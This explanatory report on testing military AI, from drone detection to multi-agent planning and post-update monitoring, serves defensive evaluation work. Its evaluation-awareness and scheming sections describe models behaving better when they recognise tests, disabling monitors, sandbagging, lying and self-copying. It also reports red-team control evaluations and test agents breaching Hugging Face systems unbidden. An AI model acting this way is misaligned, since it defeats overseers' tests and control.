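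The three specialist agents can each do good work and still produce a bad plan together. The supply agent may assume that fuel reaches the airfield on day three, while the strike agent schedules aircraft to fly from there on day two. Tests of each agent alone would find nothing wrong. Human staff officers would often notice the conflict when they talked to each other, but the system has replaced that conversation. Testers can plant such contradictions and count how many the coordinating agent catches. Requiring the agents to exchange dates and positions in a fixed format would let ordinary software catch many of these contradictions too.

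Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker who used two supposedly safe models together obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, while each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment did not involve a military planning system, so the figures can't be applied to Agent Network, but they are good evidence that testing components separately can miss dangers that arise when they are combined.

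Testing the whole system can still give misleading results if each version is run only once. The study cites research in which the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs. If identical runs of the planning system range from 60% to 80% success, one better run with a new coordinating agent doesn't show that the agent improved the system.

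### Ten narrower claims

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record cannot support a broad claim that an agent system works. They propose ten narrower claims that testing might support if the methods mature. The examples for Agent Network below are illustrative.

| Claim | Possible evidence for Agent Network |
|---|---|
| The agent has a bounded role and context | Tests of supply planning in one region, with other uses blocked |
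| Testers can recognise a bad run even if its final answer looks acceptable | Graders find errors that testers planted in recorded runs |
| Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they happen | Thousands of attempts to get a forbidden action past the check |
| Testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Repeated runs before and after a month of use |
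| They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified | Reruns with one item removed from memory |
| A correction reaches everything that relied on the wrong information in time | Testers withdraw a false report and time how long plans still rely on it |
| Testers have measured how the agents' behaviour changes when they work together | The same scenarios with agents alone and combined |
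| Testers can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately garbled messages |
| They can trace a failure to its origin and show how errors spread | A planted error that they follow from agent to agent |
| They can detect abilities or goals that emerge only in the group | Long simulated campaigns with complete logs |

The claims about a bounded role and automatic checks look the easiest to support. If the agent has to pass every order through a checker that blocks messages to combat units, testers can attack the checker as they would any other software. This works only for rules that someone can write precisely, such as "never send an order without an officer's approval", and not for rules like "follow the commander's intent". The claim about new abilities and goals is probably the hardest to support, because testers don't know what to look for.

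The study makes no claims about the fourth group, human supervision, because the evidence would have to come from experiments on people, which its review did not cover. This is a large gap for Agent Network because the department's main reassurance is that commanders stay in charge. An approval rate would not show how well officers supervise the agent, since accepting 98% of its proposals could mean that the proposals are excellent or that the officers have stopped reading them. Testers can plant bad proposals, as they planted wrong marks for the drone's analysts, and record how many the officers reject and why.

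### How much weight the study can bear

The study's finding is mostly an inference. Richard and colleagues compared descriptions of test methods with descriptions of agents but didn't test an agent, and most of the literature they used predates the deployment of agents. They are candid about this. Their list of ways a test could mislead is persuasive, but it can't show how large the errors would be.

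The evidence is also one-sided in places. The researchers read only public documents, so a classified program may already have solved some of these problems. The 240 practices come from what organisations have written down, so they don't show how often testers use each practice or how well it works. The researchers also interviewed a dozen experts, chosen through personal relationships, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Such interviews can reveal problems that documents omit, but the interviewees may share the researchers' outlook, and their agreement would not show what testers in general believe.

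An army can also make some of the old testing assumptions hold again by giving up some of an agent's features. It could limit the agent to a fixed set of tools, approve each source it uses, and clear its memory after every mission. The agent would be less capable but much easier to test, which would be worthwhile for many jobs.

### Why reliability per step is a poor guide

An agent that plans a drone search might take 50 steps, such as opening a report, checking the weather or choosing a route. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the mission, the formula for a run of successful flights also applies to the steps. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of completing all 50 without an error is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

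| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Real errors are rarely independent, so the success rate can be higher or lower than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest. Suppose the agent misunderstands its orders on one mission in ten and gets 10% of its steps wrong on that mission, but makes no errors on the other nine. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, yet it succeeds on about 90% of missions because the errors are concentrated in a few of them. But an agent may also become less reliable as its notes grow longer and earlier results feed into later ones. If its reliability is 99% for the first 25 steps and 97% for the next 25, it succeeds only 36% of the time.

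An agent can also notice and correct its own mistakes. If it corrects 80% of its errors before they do harm, only 0.2% of steps cause a lasting failure, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises from 60% to 90%. But it can only correct errors that can be undone. An agent that reads the wrong report can still open the right one, but it can't recover a drone that the enemy has shot down.

Testers therefore can't calculate a mission's success rate from tests of single steps. They have to run whole missions, and the zero-failure bound still applies. If the agent completes 59 missions of 50 steps each without failing, the army has 59 successes, not 2,950.

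### Grade the whole run

The record of a whole run, often called a trajectory, includes the sources the agent opened, the tools it used, its messages, changes to its memory and its final answer. Suppose the army asks the drone agent to find out whether enemy vehicles have moved near the bridge. Testers run 100 versions of the task and grade the record of each run.

| What happened | Runs |
|---|---|
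| Correct answer, reached acceptably | 73 |
| Correct answer, but the agent broke a rule on the way | 9 |
| Correct answer, but it relied on old or invented information | 6 |
| Wrong answer or none | 12 |

A test that scored only final answers would give the agent 88%. The fairer figure is 73%, because the agent shouldn't get credit for a correct answer that it guessed or reached after flying over a forbidden area. Testers should avoid requiring one exact sequence of steps, since the agent may reasonably check the weather before or after it reads the reports. They can instead list what every acceptable run must include, what it must never include, and which steps must come in order. They should also limit time and cost, because an agent that sends the drone out six times for one answer wastes batteries and may reveal the unit's position.

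Reading 100 long records takes people many hours. Ordinary software can check precise rules, such as whether the drone entered a forbidden area. For judgments that can't be reduced to such rules, some testers use another language model as a judge. Richard and colleagues would use these judges only for exploration and triage, and the evidence they cite supports this limit. In the first benchmark that compared judges of agents' runs with expert labels, no judge did well on every type of task. Rewording the scoring rules without changing their meaning can change a judge's verdict. In another experiment, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised false positive rates by up to 90%.

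A faulty judge can also understate a decline. Suppose it approves 95% of good runs and 30% of bad ones. When 73 of 100 runs are good, it approves about 77, which is close to the true number. If an update leaves only 53 good runs, it approves about 64, so a 20-point fall looks like a 13-point fall. People should grade a random sample of the same runs so that the testers can estimate both error rates.

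### When the model recognises a test

An agent may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. By 2025, they had found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use at rates well above chance.

The UK AI Security Institute measured the ability in two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports the results.

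| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned unprompted that it was in a test | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model was much better at recognising tests, but a tester who counted only its unprompted remarks would have concluded that the problem had almost disappeared. Testers who repeat the measurement should also ask the model whether real conversations are tests, because a model that says half of those are tests too isn't telling the two apart.

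Suppose an older and a newer agent both skip a required check on 10% of real missions and unrecognised tests, but on only 1% of the tests they recognise. If the older agent recognised 12.5% of its test runs, testers would see it skip the check on 8.9% of all its test runs. If the newer agent recognised 45.5%, they would see it skip the check on 5.9%. The newer agent would appear to skip the check a third less often, although both behaved the same in the field. Discarding the runs in which the newer agent mentions a test would barely help if it does so only 2.3% of the time.

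Researchers disagree about whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour this much. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link unprompted remarks about tests with more refusals and inflated safety scores. But a suspicious request might prompt both the remark and the refusal, so the link doesn't prove that recognition is the cause. Experiments that alter the model are stronger evidence. According to *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), Anthropic suppressed signs of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that saying they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning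 models behave. The findings are compatible if a model's remarks about being tested are a poor sign of whatever drives its behaviour.

Uncertainty about the size of the effect is already enough to spoil some tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned (had goals other than those people intended) because the model so often mentioned being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes Anthropic's account of what is probably the same case. In that account, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6 but did not believe it could learn much without substantial further experiments. The model often mentioned being tested in Apollo's tests but rarely did so in the British ones, so the rate evidently depends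 on the test as well as the model.

Military testers can make tests harder for a model to recognize by replaying real tasks from past exercises, removing place names that appear only on test ranges, and using the same message formats in tests and operations. They can also compare test runs with the agent's logs from ordinary use. If the agent checks its sources in 99% of test runs but only 90% of the time in ordinary use, the test results are too optimistic. Testers could also repeat Anthropic's experiment if they had access to the model's internals, which the army would need to secure in the contract.

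### Test for concealment before the operational test

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, October 2025) proposes making checks for such problems a standard part of military testing. It draws on Apollo's work to recommend that the department test leading models for reliability and governability. A reliable model consistently does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable actions. A governable model is one that people can disengage or switch off when it misbehaves.

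The proposal has two kinds of test. The first looks for scheming, which means pursuing unintended goals while hiding them. Testers would check whether the model disables monitoring, deliberately underperforms, lies about its actions, or tries to copy itself elsewhere, among other behaviours. The second, a control evaluation, tests the safeguards around the model. Testers would assume the model is hostile and try to get harmful actions past its monitors and access limits.

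Both kinds would start in developmental testing, where the model can do little damage. Only models that did well enough would go on to operational testing, which would begin with unclassified information and low-stakes work such as processing documents. Testers would then gradually give the model more access and send any worrying behaviour back to developmental testing.

Pistillo and Stix also want testers to set acceptable failure rates in the test plan before testing begins. A plan might allow at most two hidden rule violations in 3,000 runs. Meeting that limit would suggest a true rate below about 0.2% in those conditions. The acceptable rate should depend on how strongly the testers pushed the model to misbehave, because a model that lies after being given a harmful goal is less alarming than one that lies unprompted. The department could write these limits into its prototype agreements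 and refuse a production contract to a vendor whose model exceeded them.

The proposal is sensible, though Apollo has an interest in the government requiring tests of the kind it performs. The proposal acknowledges that no evaluation can prove a model is reliable and that nobody can yet set a precise threshold for scheming. A model's ability to recognize tests weakens the scheming tests in particular, because a model that hides its goals has a strong reason to behave well when it suspects a test. Control evaluations are less affected, since people can play the hostile model. An army with a small budget should probably start with those. Neither kind of evaluation replaces tests for ordinary mistakes, which may well cause more failures than scheming.

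OpenAI has acknowledged similar limits in its own tests. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company said that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Test ranges for agents must be isolated from outside networks because agents under test can act on real systems. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) reports that agents under test did so in 2026, including on the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, which they breached without any instruction to attack.

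Army Cyber Command is giving its AI agents more responsibility in stages. According to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), it began in April with a handful of roles and now assigns agents to defending, operating and attacking networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said that people check the agents' work daily and decide which tasks still need human review. For now, a person remains in the loop for all the work. This is a careful way to begin, but Eubank gave no figures for how well an agent must perform before it can work alone. Without a threshold set in advance, busy staff could stop checking after a few good weeks.

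Agent Network could follow the same path with written criteria. Its agents might first draft supply plans from unclassified data, a task in which a mistake would mean a late delivery. The department could let them propose targets only after they had completed a set number of full runs without breaking a rule, and after officers in realistic trials had caught most of the planted errors. The department could publish the stages and the required number of runs without revealing how to fool the agents.

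## Testing again after every change and during use

The report on the drone's operational test covers one version of the model, one camera, one group of analysts and one enemy, and any of these can change within weeks. The army can't stop the enemy from changing, but it decides when a new model goes onto the aircraft and can keep one version fixed during a test. The Pentagon's research and engineering office, USD(R&E), therefore goes a little too far, at least for the drone, when it calls fixed configurations for testing "a thing of the past".

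The Army is changing its testing methods for similar reasons. The Army Test and Evaluation Command's *ATEC Continuous Evaluation Campaign* accepts the complaint that testing costs too much and takes too long. The command plans to replace its old sequence of tests, which gave little feedback before one final report, with campaigns that deliver soldiers' feedback early and continuously. These campaigns need rules for what to retest and when. Without them, testers will either repeat every test each month, which no army can afford, or choose which tests to repeat based on convenience.

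### Match the retest to the change

Three levels of retest cover most cases. In an automatic regression test, software runs stored cases through the old and new versions and compares the results, which takes hours. A focused retest uses ordinary analysts or flights to test the part of the mission that the change affects, and takes days. A full operational test repeats the three-week field trial.

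| What changes | Example for the drone | Minimum response | When to do more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Monthly retraining on similar photographs | Automatic regression test | Focused retest if the number or type of marks changes noticeably |
| Prompt (standing instructions to the language model) | Reports must now give the time first | Automatic regression test | Focused retest if commanders will see different facts |
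| Sensor | A camera with a wider view | Focused retest with flights and analysts | Full test if the army adds a thermal camera to fly at night |
| Data feed | The screen now shows friendly positions | Focused retest with analysts | Full test if the feed starts to decide which marks they see |
| Mission | Marks now go to a missile unit as targets | Full operational test | |
| Terrain | Farmland to desert | Focused retest over the new ground, before any use there | Full test if the unit also has to work differently |
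| Enemy tactics | A new camouflage net | Focused retest against the net, within days | Full test if the enemy changes how it moves and fights |
| Operators | New analysts with half the training | Focused retest with the new analysts | Full test if the army removes the analyst |

The minimum applies to one change at a time. If a new model, a new prompt and a new data feed arrive in the same month, they can interact, so the army should do at least a focused retest. Richard and colleagues point to plans, already used for medical devices, that authorise a limited range of changes in advance. With such a plan, the army could let routine retraining go ahead after an automatic test, without a meeting each month.

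Compressing a model or converting it for another chip also counts as a change, even without retraining. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024), DOT&E-sponsored research by several universities, found that conversion can slow a model down without crashing it, a fault that traditional tests often miss. The automatic test should therefore run on the drone's own computer and record the time per picture as well as the marks.

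The same research offers a way to find which changes in terrain or light call for a retest. The researchers took a public set of overhead images and recorded five conditions for each, including image resolution, type of landscape, hour of day and season. They trained 31 detection models, each time leaving one level of one condition out of the training data, and compared the models' results with and without that condition. Leaving out levels of resolution, landscape or hour significantly affected precision, recall and their combined score, while season significantly affected only recall. The researchers also included a random label as a control, and it had no significant effect, which supports the method.

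These results suggest that an army should retest promptly when it changes cameras, moves to a different landscape or starts flying at dawn. But they come from a single dataset and a small model, and the experiment withheld only one condition at a time, so it couldn't show what happens when two change together. The army would do better to repeat the experiment with its own photographs, which would take some computing time.

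### Compare the old and new versions on the same cases

Suppose the developer retrains the drone's model and testers run both versions on 200 stored photographs, each from a different flight. The old version gets 180 right and the new one 172.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 162 | 18 | 180 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 172 | 28 | 200 |

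The new version appears to have lost four percentage points. Pictures that both versions got right, or both got wrong, provide no information about which is better, so the exact McNemar test counts only the 28 on which they differed. If the versions were equally good, each of the 28 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 10 is

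*p* = 2 × [C(28,0) + C(28,1) + … + C(28,10)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.18,

where C(28,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of 28. Equally good versions would produce a gap this large about 18% of the time, so testers can't tell the loss from chance.

This result does not show that the new version is as good as the old one, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. If the new version were four points worse, with the same pattern of disagreements, a test on 200 pictures would detect the drop only about one time in four. Testers would need roughly 700 pictures for an 80% chance of detecting it.

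A rule that accepts every update unless the loss is statistically significant therefore rewards small test sets. With 20 pictures, almost any update would pass. A non-inferiority test reverses the burden: the new version passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than a margin the army has chosen. If the two versions are in fact equally good, the number of pictures needed for an 80% chance of passing, at a 5% risk of accepting a version that has lost the full margin, is approximately

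*n* = 6.2 × *d* / *m*²,

where *d* is the share of pictures on which the versions disagree (14% here) and *m* is the margin.

| Largest acceptable loss | Pictures needed |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 350 |
| 3 points | 960 |
| 2 points | 2,200 |
| 1 point | 8,700 |

If the army accepts a loss of at most five points, the new version fails the test on the 200 pictures, because the army can't rule out a larger loss. That doesn't prove the version is bad, and the army can test it on more pictures.

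The army has to choose the margin before anyone runs the new version, because a program manager with a deadline could easily decide after seeing the results that eight points is acceptable. The margin should be based on what the mission requires. In the trial with analysts, the unit found 70% of the enemy's vehicles against a target of two thirds, so it had only slightly more than three points to spare.

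Small losses also add up. If each monthly update lowers the model's score by one point, each might pass a test for a three-point drop from the previous month's version, but the model would score 12 points lower after a year. Testers should therefore also compare each new version with the last one that went through an operational test.

The total can also hide a large loss in one condition. Suppose 40 of the 200 pictures show vehicles under nets, and the new version got 12 of these wrong that the old one got right, with no gains. Its score on these pictures has fallen from 32 to 20, while on the other 160 it is slightly better than the old version. A 12-to-0 split would happen by chance about once in 2,000 times. Testers should name beforehand the conditions they will check. If they look at ten conditions and raise an alarm whenever *p* is below 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm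 is up to 40%.

### Test sets wear out

Repeated use makes a test set less informative, even if the developer never sees the pictures. Suppose every version the developer submits has actually lost three points, and each has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one of 12 versions will pass is about 46%. To hold the overall risk to 5%, testers would have to cut the risk per attempt to about 0.4%, which takes about twice as many pictures. Information leaked through the reported results would add to the risk.

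Test sets also go out of date. In *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) advise updating test data and metrics regularly so they match the environment where the system works. The Department of Defense, in its manual on AI, expects the independent test dataset to grow over time. Adding data alone doesn't solve the problem of wear, because the old pictures stay in the set.

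A better practice is to record each use of a test picture and retire the picture after a fixed number of uses, say ten. Testers can then give the retired pictures to the developer to fix faults. Replacing the whole set at once would make this year's scores impossible to compare with last year's, so testers should replace part of it each quarter. They should run both the fielded version and the candidate version on all the new pictures.

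Failures from the field make excellent regression cases, but using them to fill gaps in the main test set biases comparisons between versions. If 50 pictures are in the set because the fielded version missed them, that version scores zero on them, and almost any replacement will look like an improvement. These failures belong in a separate set with its own score.

### Watch the system in use

Regression tests begin when someone declares a change. The enemy will change its tactics without announcing it, so the drone's unit has to monitor the drone during ordinary missions. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that developers usually wait for problems to appear before responding, and that some don't monitor their systems at all.

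The input is the easiest thing to monitor. Suppose 60% of the test pictures showed dry fields, 10% wet soil and 30% streets, but after heavy rain the shares are 30%, 45% and 25%. Half the sum of the absolute differences is 35%, so about a third of the pictures now come from a different kind of ground. If the model's recall was 92% on dry fields, 70% on wet soil and 90% on streets, and vehicles are equally common on all three, testers can predict without checking the model's output on any new pictures that overall recall has fallen from 89% to 82%.

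The prediction fails if the model's performance on each kind of ground has also changed. One cause is concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. If the enemy starts moving ammunition in ordinary milk lorries, the pictures will look the same, but the lorries will now be military vehicles. Only people with information beyond the pictures can detect the change.

People therefore also need to check a random sample of outputs. Checking marks is easy because analysts already do it, but finding missed vehicles is much harder. If one picture in a hundred contains a vehicle and the model finds 90% of them, only about one unmarked picture in 940 contains a missed vehicle. A person who checks 500 unmarked pictures a week, at ten seconds each, spends 83 minutes and finds a missed vehicle about every other week. If recall falls to 60%, the same person will find about two a week.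 This increase is a weak signal, but it may be the only one the unit has. Including pictures that the model almost marked would turn up more misses for the same effort, but testers would have to allow for the uneven sampling when they calculate recall.

A control chart helps the army decide when a change is large enough to act on. Suppose analysts check 400 marks a week and normally reject 77% of them. The standard error of the weekly rejection rate is √(0.77 × 0.23 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points, and the army can set the alarm two or three standard errors above the normal rate.

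| Alarm limit | False alarms when nothing has changed | Average wait after a rise to 81% | Average wait after a rise to 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81.2% (two standard errors) | One in 44 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 1 week |
| 83.3% (three standard errors) | One in about 740 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 1.2 weeks |

Both limits catch the large rise quickly. For the smaller rise, the army has to choose between more false alarms and a longer delay. At one false alarm per unit every 44 weeks, an army with 100 such units would have about two a week, and staff may start to ignore them. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that drift detectors tend to raise too many false alarms. Marks from the same field or analyst are also correlated, so the real false alarm rate will be higher than the table's. Testers should set the limits from the variation they observe over several quiet weeks.

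A cumulative sum chart works better for a slow decline because it adds up small weekly excesses until they reach a limit. The baseline has to stay fixed. Some monitoring tools update it automatically, and Richard and colleagues warn that such a tool can absorb a gradual decline into the baseline. If rejections rise by one point a month and the tool compares each month with the last, it may never raise an alarm.

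The share of rejected marks also depends on the analysts. If tired analysts start to accept everything, the share falls and the chart appears to show an improvement. The army can guard against this by having a second analyst recheck a few dozen accepted marks each week.

AI agents also need a check for changes that come from their memory. Richard and colleagues describe keeping a frozen copy of the approved agent and regularly replaying a sample of real tasks through it. If the frozen copy and the agent in use increasingly disagree, by more than two runs of the same agent normally would, someone should investigate. The disagreement may be harmless, since the agent is supposed to learn about the situation.

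### Why monitoring is harder in war

An army may never find out whether a vehicle it destroyed was military. Suppose a unit reports 100 military vehicles, and patrols later reach 40 of them and confirm 38. Anywhere from 38% to 98% of the reports could be correct, depending on the 60 vehicles nobody checked. The 95% rate among the checked vehicles may not hold for the rest, because patrols reach the places their own side has captured, and those may differ from the others. The army should record the other 60 as unknown. If it records them as confirmed kills and the developer trains on those records, the model will learn any mistakes among them as correct. Checking a random sample of reports with another drone or another kind of sensor would provide better evidence than any number of photographs of wreckage.

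Broken communications cause a similar bias. Suppose drones fly 100 missions in a month, but logs arrive from only 80, and 72 of those missions succeeded. The reported success rate is 90%. But the missing 20 may be the missions under the heaviest jamming. If half of them failed, the real rate is 82%. Drones should store their logs until they land, and the monthly report should state how many missions have no logs and where they took place, including missions from which the drone never returned.

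Secrecy limits who can investigate faults. The developer may not be allowed to see pictures from the front, and two allied units may not be able to compare their results. The army can run the monitoring software on its classified network and send the developer only summary statistics, such as recall by type of terrain. This protects the pictures but makes faults harder to diagnose, so at least a few of the developer's engineers should hold security clearances before the first problem occurs.

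The greatest difficulty is that the enemy can cause the drift deliberately. Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that an attacker may introduce concept drift to manipulate a system. If every enemy unit suddenly has a net that defeats the drone, performance can collapse much faster than it would when the seasons change. A careful enemy might use the net only for its most valuable vehicles, so that average performance would hardly change. The enemy might also use decoys to set off alarms and persuade the army to ground its drones. Investigators should look for a hostile cause whenever performance changes suddenly in one area, and they should keep the alarm limits secret.

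### Decide who can restrict or withdraw the system

An alarm is useful only if someone has the authority to act on it. The Department of Defense manual doesn't specify who may disengage a system or return it to an earlier version. For the drone, the army could divide the authority as follows.

| Action | Example | Who orders it | Who lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Rejected marks exceed the limit | Monitoring software or any analyst | The monitoring team, once it knows the cause |
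| Restrict | No unit may treat a wood as empty because the drone found nothing | The company commander | The next commander up, after a focused retest |
| Return to the earlier version | Rejections jump the day after an update | The program's duty officer, or the company commander if communications are down | The program manager, after the new version passes a regression test |
| Withdraw | Reports include many civilian vehicles with every version | The commander of the force | The same commander, with written advice from the test agency |

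People close to the problem should be able to reduce reliance on the system quickly, but lifting a restriction should require evidence. The main objection is that a cautious officer could ground a drone that soldiers badly need, and a patrol without it may walk into an ambush. A senior commander should therefore be able to keep the drone in use after an alarm, provided that the commander puts the decision in writing, warns the units concerned and sets an end date.

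Returning to an earlier version also takes preparation. Newer software libraries can be incompatible with an old model, so engineers should check every month that the old version still runs. Each drone should carry the old version on board, because jamming may prevent a download. The vendor of a commercial language model may switch off an old version, so the contract has to require the vendor to keep it available. Restoring an agent's old software leaves any false conclusions in its memory, but restoring its old memory erases what it has since learned about the enemy.

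The limits are still largely a matter of judgement. According to Richard and colleagues, nobody has yet established how much an agent's behaviour should change before the agent is retested, returned to an earlier version or retired. An army should begin with cautious limits and adjust them as it learns which alarms signalled real problems.

### Give evidence an expiry date

Some evidence goes out of date without triggering an alert. Richard and colleagues propose giving each remaining uncertainty defined expiry conditions and a named owner. The army can do this for each claim in the drone's assurance case. The claim that the drone's computer withstands vibration might expire after two years. The claim about nets might expire after 60 days or when intelligence staff report a new net, whichever comes first. The claim about analysts might expire when half of those who took the same course as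 the test analysts have left.

For changes in the operating conditions, testers can calculate an expiry point. Suppose 59 flights without a failure supported a success rate of at least 95%, and a share *q* of flights now takes place in conditions that nobody tested. In the worst case, all of those flights fail. If nothing else has changed, the success rate is then at least

(1 − *q*) × 95%.

If the army requires 85%, the evidence is no longer enough once more than about 10% of flights are in untested conditions. The drone will probably still do better than 85% at that point, but no test will have shown it.

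When a claim expires, the owner should have to retest the system, restrict its use or accept the risk in writing. Withdrawal should not be automatic, since it could remove useful equipment in the middle of a battle. But an owner who can renew a claim with a signature will be tempted to do so indefinitely, so a reasonable rule would allow only one extension without new data.

### What fits into 30 days

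The department's goal of deploying AI models within 30 days of their release suits new commercial language models better than it suits drones. Suppose a vendor releases a model that could replace the one that writes the drone unit's reports and answers the commander's questions. The timetable below assumes that, before the release, the army has approved a standing test plan, prepared the test questions, signed the contract and booked the people needed for the test.

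| Days | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Engineers install the model on an isolated network, record its version and settings, and connect it to copies of old reports |
| 4–10 | Testers ask it 1,000 stored questions, and people grade the answers |
| 4–17 | A red team repeats its earlier attacks, then designs new ones |
| 11–17 | Twelve officers use the model on recorded missions with planted errors |
| 18–24 | The army corrects the standing instructions once, and testers repeat the grading with 500 unused questions |
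| 25–27 | The test agency reports, and the responsible commander decides |
| 28–30 | One headquarters starts to use the model, with the old one on standby |

Grading takes much of the time. If two people spend three minutes each on every answer, 1,000 answers take 100 hours, or five working days for four graders who can each concentrate for five hours a day. The Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering's *DT&E of Software Guidebook* calls for as much automation as practicable. Software could check simple facts such as positions and times, but people would still have to judge the rest.

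The trial with officers can detect only large problems. If each of the 12 officers sees 20 planted errors and they catch 80% overall, the trial yields 240 decisions. But decisions by the same person are correlated, and with a correlation of 0.1, the 240 provide only as much information as about 83 independent ones. The true catch rate could then be between about 71% and 89%.

A second correction or a full operational test would not fit in 30 days. The drone's operational test took three weeks in the field, not counting the time to write the report. Evidence about rare errors would also have to wait, because showing that the model invents a vehicle in at most one report in 1,000 requires about 3,000 reports without an invention, which would take the same four graders another three weeks. A 30-day test also cannot show how officers will treat the model after six months of good answers.

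The commander therefore needs to be free to refuse the model on day 27, or to approve it for only some tasks. The model might be allowed to draft reports that an analyst checks line by line, but not to answer the commander's questions directly. The army could set that approval to expire on day 90 and use the extra 60 days to look for rare errors and watch how the first headquarters uses the model.

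## Making continuous testing work across the whole department

Testing one new language model within 30 days would take four graders, 12 officers, a red team and a test agency that has time for the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, says the department had reported 378 uses of AI by that February. Many of them will change several times a year. Continuous testing therefore depends heavily on how many people can run the tests and check the results.

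### What is left of DOT&E

On 27 May 2025, Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any function that was redundant or not required by law, and to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. GAO reviewed the results a year later. Military Times reported that the office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the order. It had to end contractor support within seven days, and it issued six rounds of layoff notices between June and October. It regained some posts and had 45 by September 2025.

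Press accounts put the cut at between half and 80%, mainly because they count different people. A defence official told DefenseScoop that 94 people worked at the office before the order, 82 of them civilians. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) compared those 94 with the 45 who were to remain, a cut of about half. The planned cut to authorised civilian posts was much larger, at 76% (from 126 to 30), probably because many of the 126 were vacant. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* gave the new total as 46 because it separately added a senior executive whom the order seems to include in the 30 civilians.

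None of these figures includes the contractors, who numbered between 100 and 200. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist at DOT&E, apparently did include them when he told the magazine that the office was losing 80% of its manpower. In the order, 45 is the total of civilian and military staff, but in GAO's later figures it is the number of civilian posts alone.

GAO's unit-by-unit figures for civilian posts in May 2025 add up to 89 instead of 126, perhaps because vacant or administrative posts are counted differently in the two totals.

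| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

If the reconnaissance drone were on the oversight list, it would probably be assigned to the land and expeditionary unit, which recovered least. DOT&E also lost its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. That directorate would have been a natural choice to maintain the AI manual, so its loss may partly explain why DOT&E hasn't updated it.

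The oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 since 2021. It shrank partly because of staff cuts, but also because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. The average load still rose, from about 3.7 programs per civilian post before the staff cuts to 4.7 in January 2026, leaving out the front office and the unassigned post. GAO also found that some staff had to cover programs outside their expertise.

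Test oversight is thinnest on the fast acquisition routes. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live fire testing. They were describing a possibility rather than a proven case, but an office that oversees about one in seven efforts would probably miss most cases.

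The speed of the cut caused additional problems. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre, manages the department's raw test data, and when work on its contract stopped, DOT&E's staff had trouble accessing the data for about two months. The office also lost all but one of its senior executives. Its deputy directors had ranked roughly with two-star generals, which must have helped the office get test results from reluctant services.

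GAO concluded that the cuts make weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Much of its evidence comes from the remaining staff, who had reason to resent the cuts but also knew the workload best.

### The small office for responsible AI

"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, which includes testing and monitoring as well as ethics. A CDAO division leads the work. In February 2026 the division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to Military Times. In April, 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan were still incomplete.

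The second figure is hard to interpret because the efforts vary widely in size. One of the first the department completed was having its components, such as the services and defence agencies, name someone to lead the work. That is useful, but it is a much smaller task than building a tool to monitor fielded models.

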